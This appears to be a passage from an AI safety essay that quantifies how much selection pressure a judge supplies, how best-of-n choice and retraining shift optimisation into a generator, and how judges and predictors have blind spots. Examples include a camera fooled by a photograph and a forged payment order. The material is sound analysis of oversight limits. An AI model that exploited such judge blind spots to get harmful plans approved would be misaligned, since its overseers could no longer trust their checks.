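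The judge's errors set another limit. If $t$ and $f$ are again its chances of accepting a good and a bad plan, acceptance supplies at most $\log_2(t/f)$ bits. A judge that accepts every good plan and one in a million bad plans supplies at most about 20 bits. If only one plan in $10^{10}$ is good, this judge accepts about 10,000 bad plans for every good one.

The first commenter answered that people can check a plan repeatedly and combine several sources of information. Four independent checks that each pass one bad plan in 1,000 would together supply about 40 bits. But another commenter doubted that the checks would be independent. If one bad plan in 10,000 fools every available check, all the checks together can supply at most 13.3 bits.

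### Amount of selection, generator or judge

If people choose from small pools, most of the danger comes from the generator. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it was from the generator alone. If one plan in a million is harmful but convincing, a person choosing from 1,000 plans will pick such a plan at most one time in 1,000. But a small pool offers little protection against a generator that mostly proposes harmful plans. If only one plan in 10,000 is safe, more than 90% of pools of 1,000 contain no safe plan.

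As the pool grows, the judge's errors matter more. Among $10^{10}$ plans from the safer generator, about 10,000 are harmful but convincing, and the learned judge may rate one of them highest.

Better predictions may not remove such blind spots. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. Using it directly for planning would probably require some access to its latent knowledge, meaning information that the model holds internally but its predictions don't reveal. Someone who wants to keep a diamond safe might choose the plan after which the camera is most likely to show a diamond, but the prediction would still be correct if a thief took the diamond and left a photograph of it in front of the lens. The tenant's software has the same weakness if it only predicts whether the money will reach her account, since a forged payment order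 could also put it there.

Retraining can move the goal-directed behaviour from the selection loop into the generator. If the system only selects plans, switching off the judge stops the cart from heading for the flag. If developers train the generator to reproduce the chosen steps, the cart will move in the chosen direction about 94% of the time without a judge. Selection also accumulates over repeated rounds of retraining. If the generator imitates the chosen plans perfectly, four rounds of choosing from 1,000 plans are equivalent to one choice from $10^{12}$, or about 40 bits of selection, although the judge reads only 4,000 plans.

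What the generator learns depends on its training examples. If the flag was always on the right, the generator may have learned only to go right, which would produce the same steps as heading for the flag. If it can see the flag and was trained with it in many positions, it is more likely to have learned to compare the two directions and choose the one that leads to the flag. Placing the flag on the left would show whether it had learned to do this.
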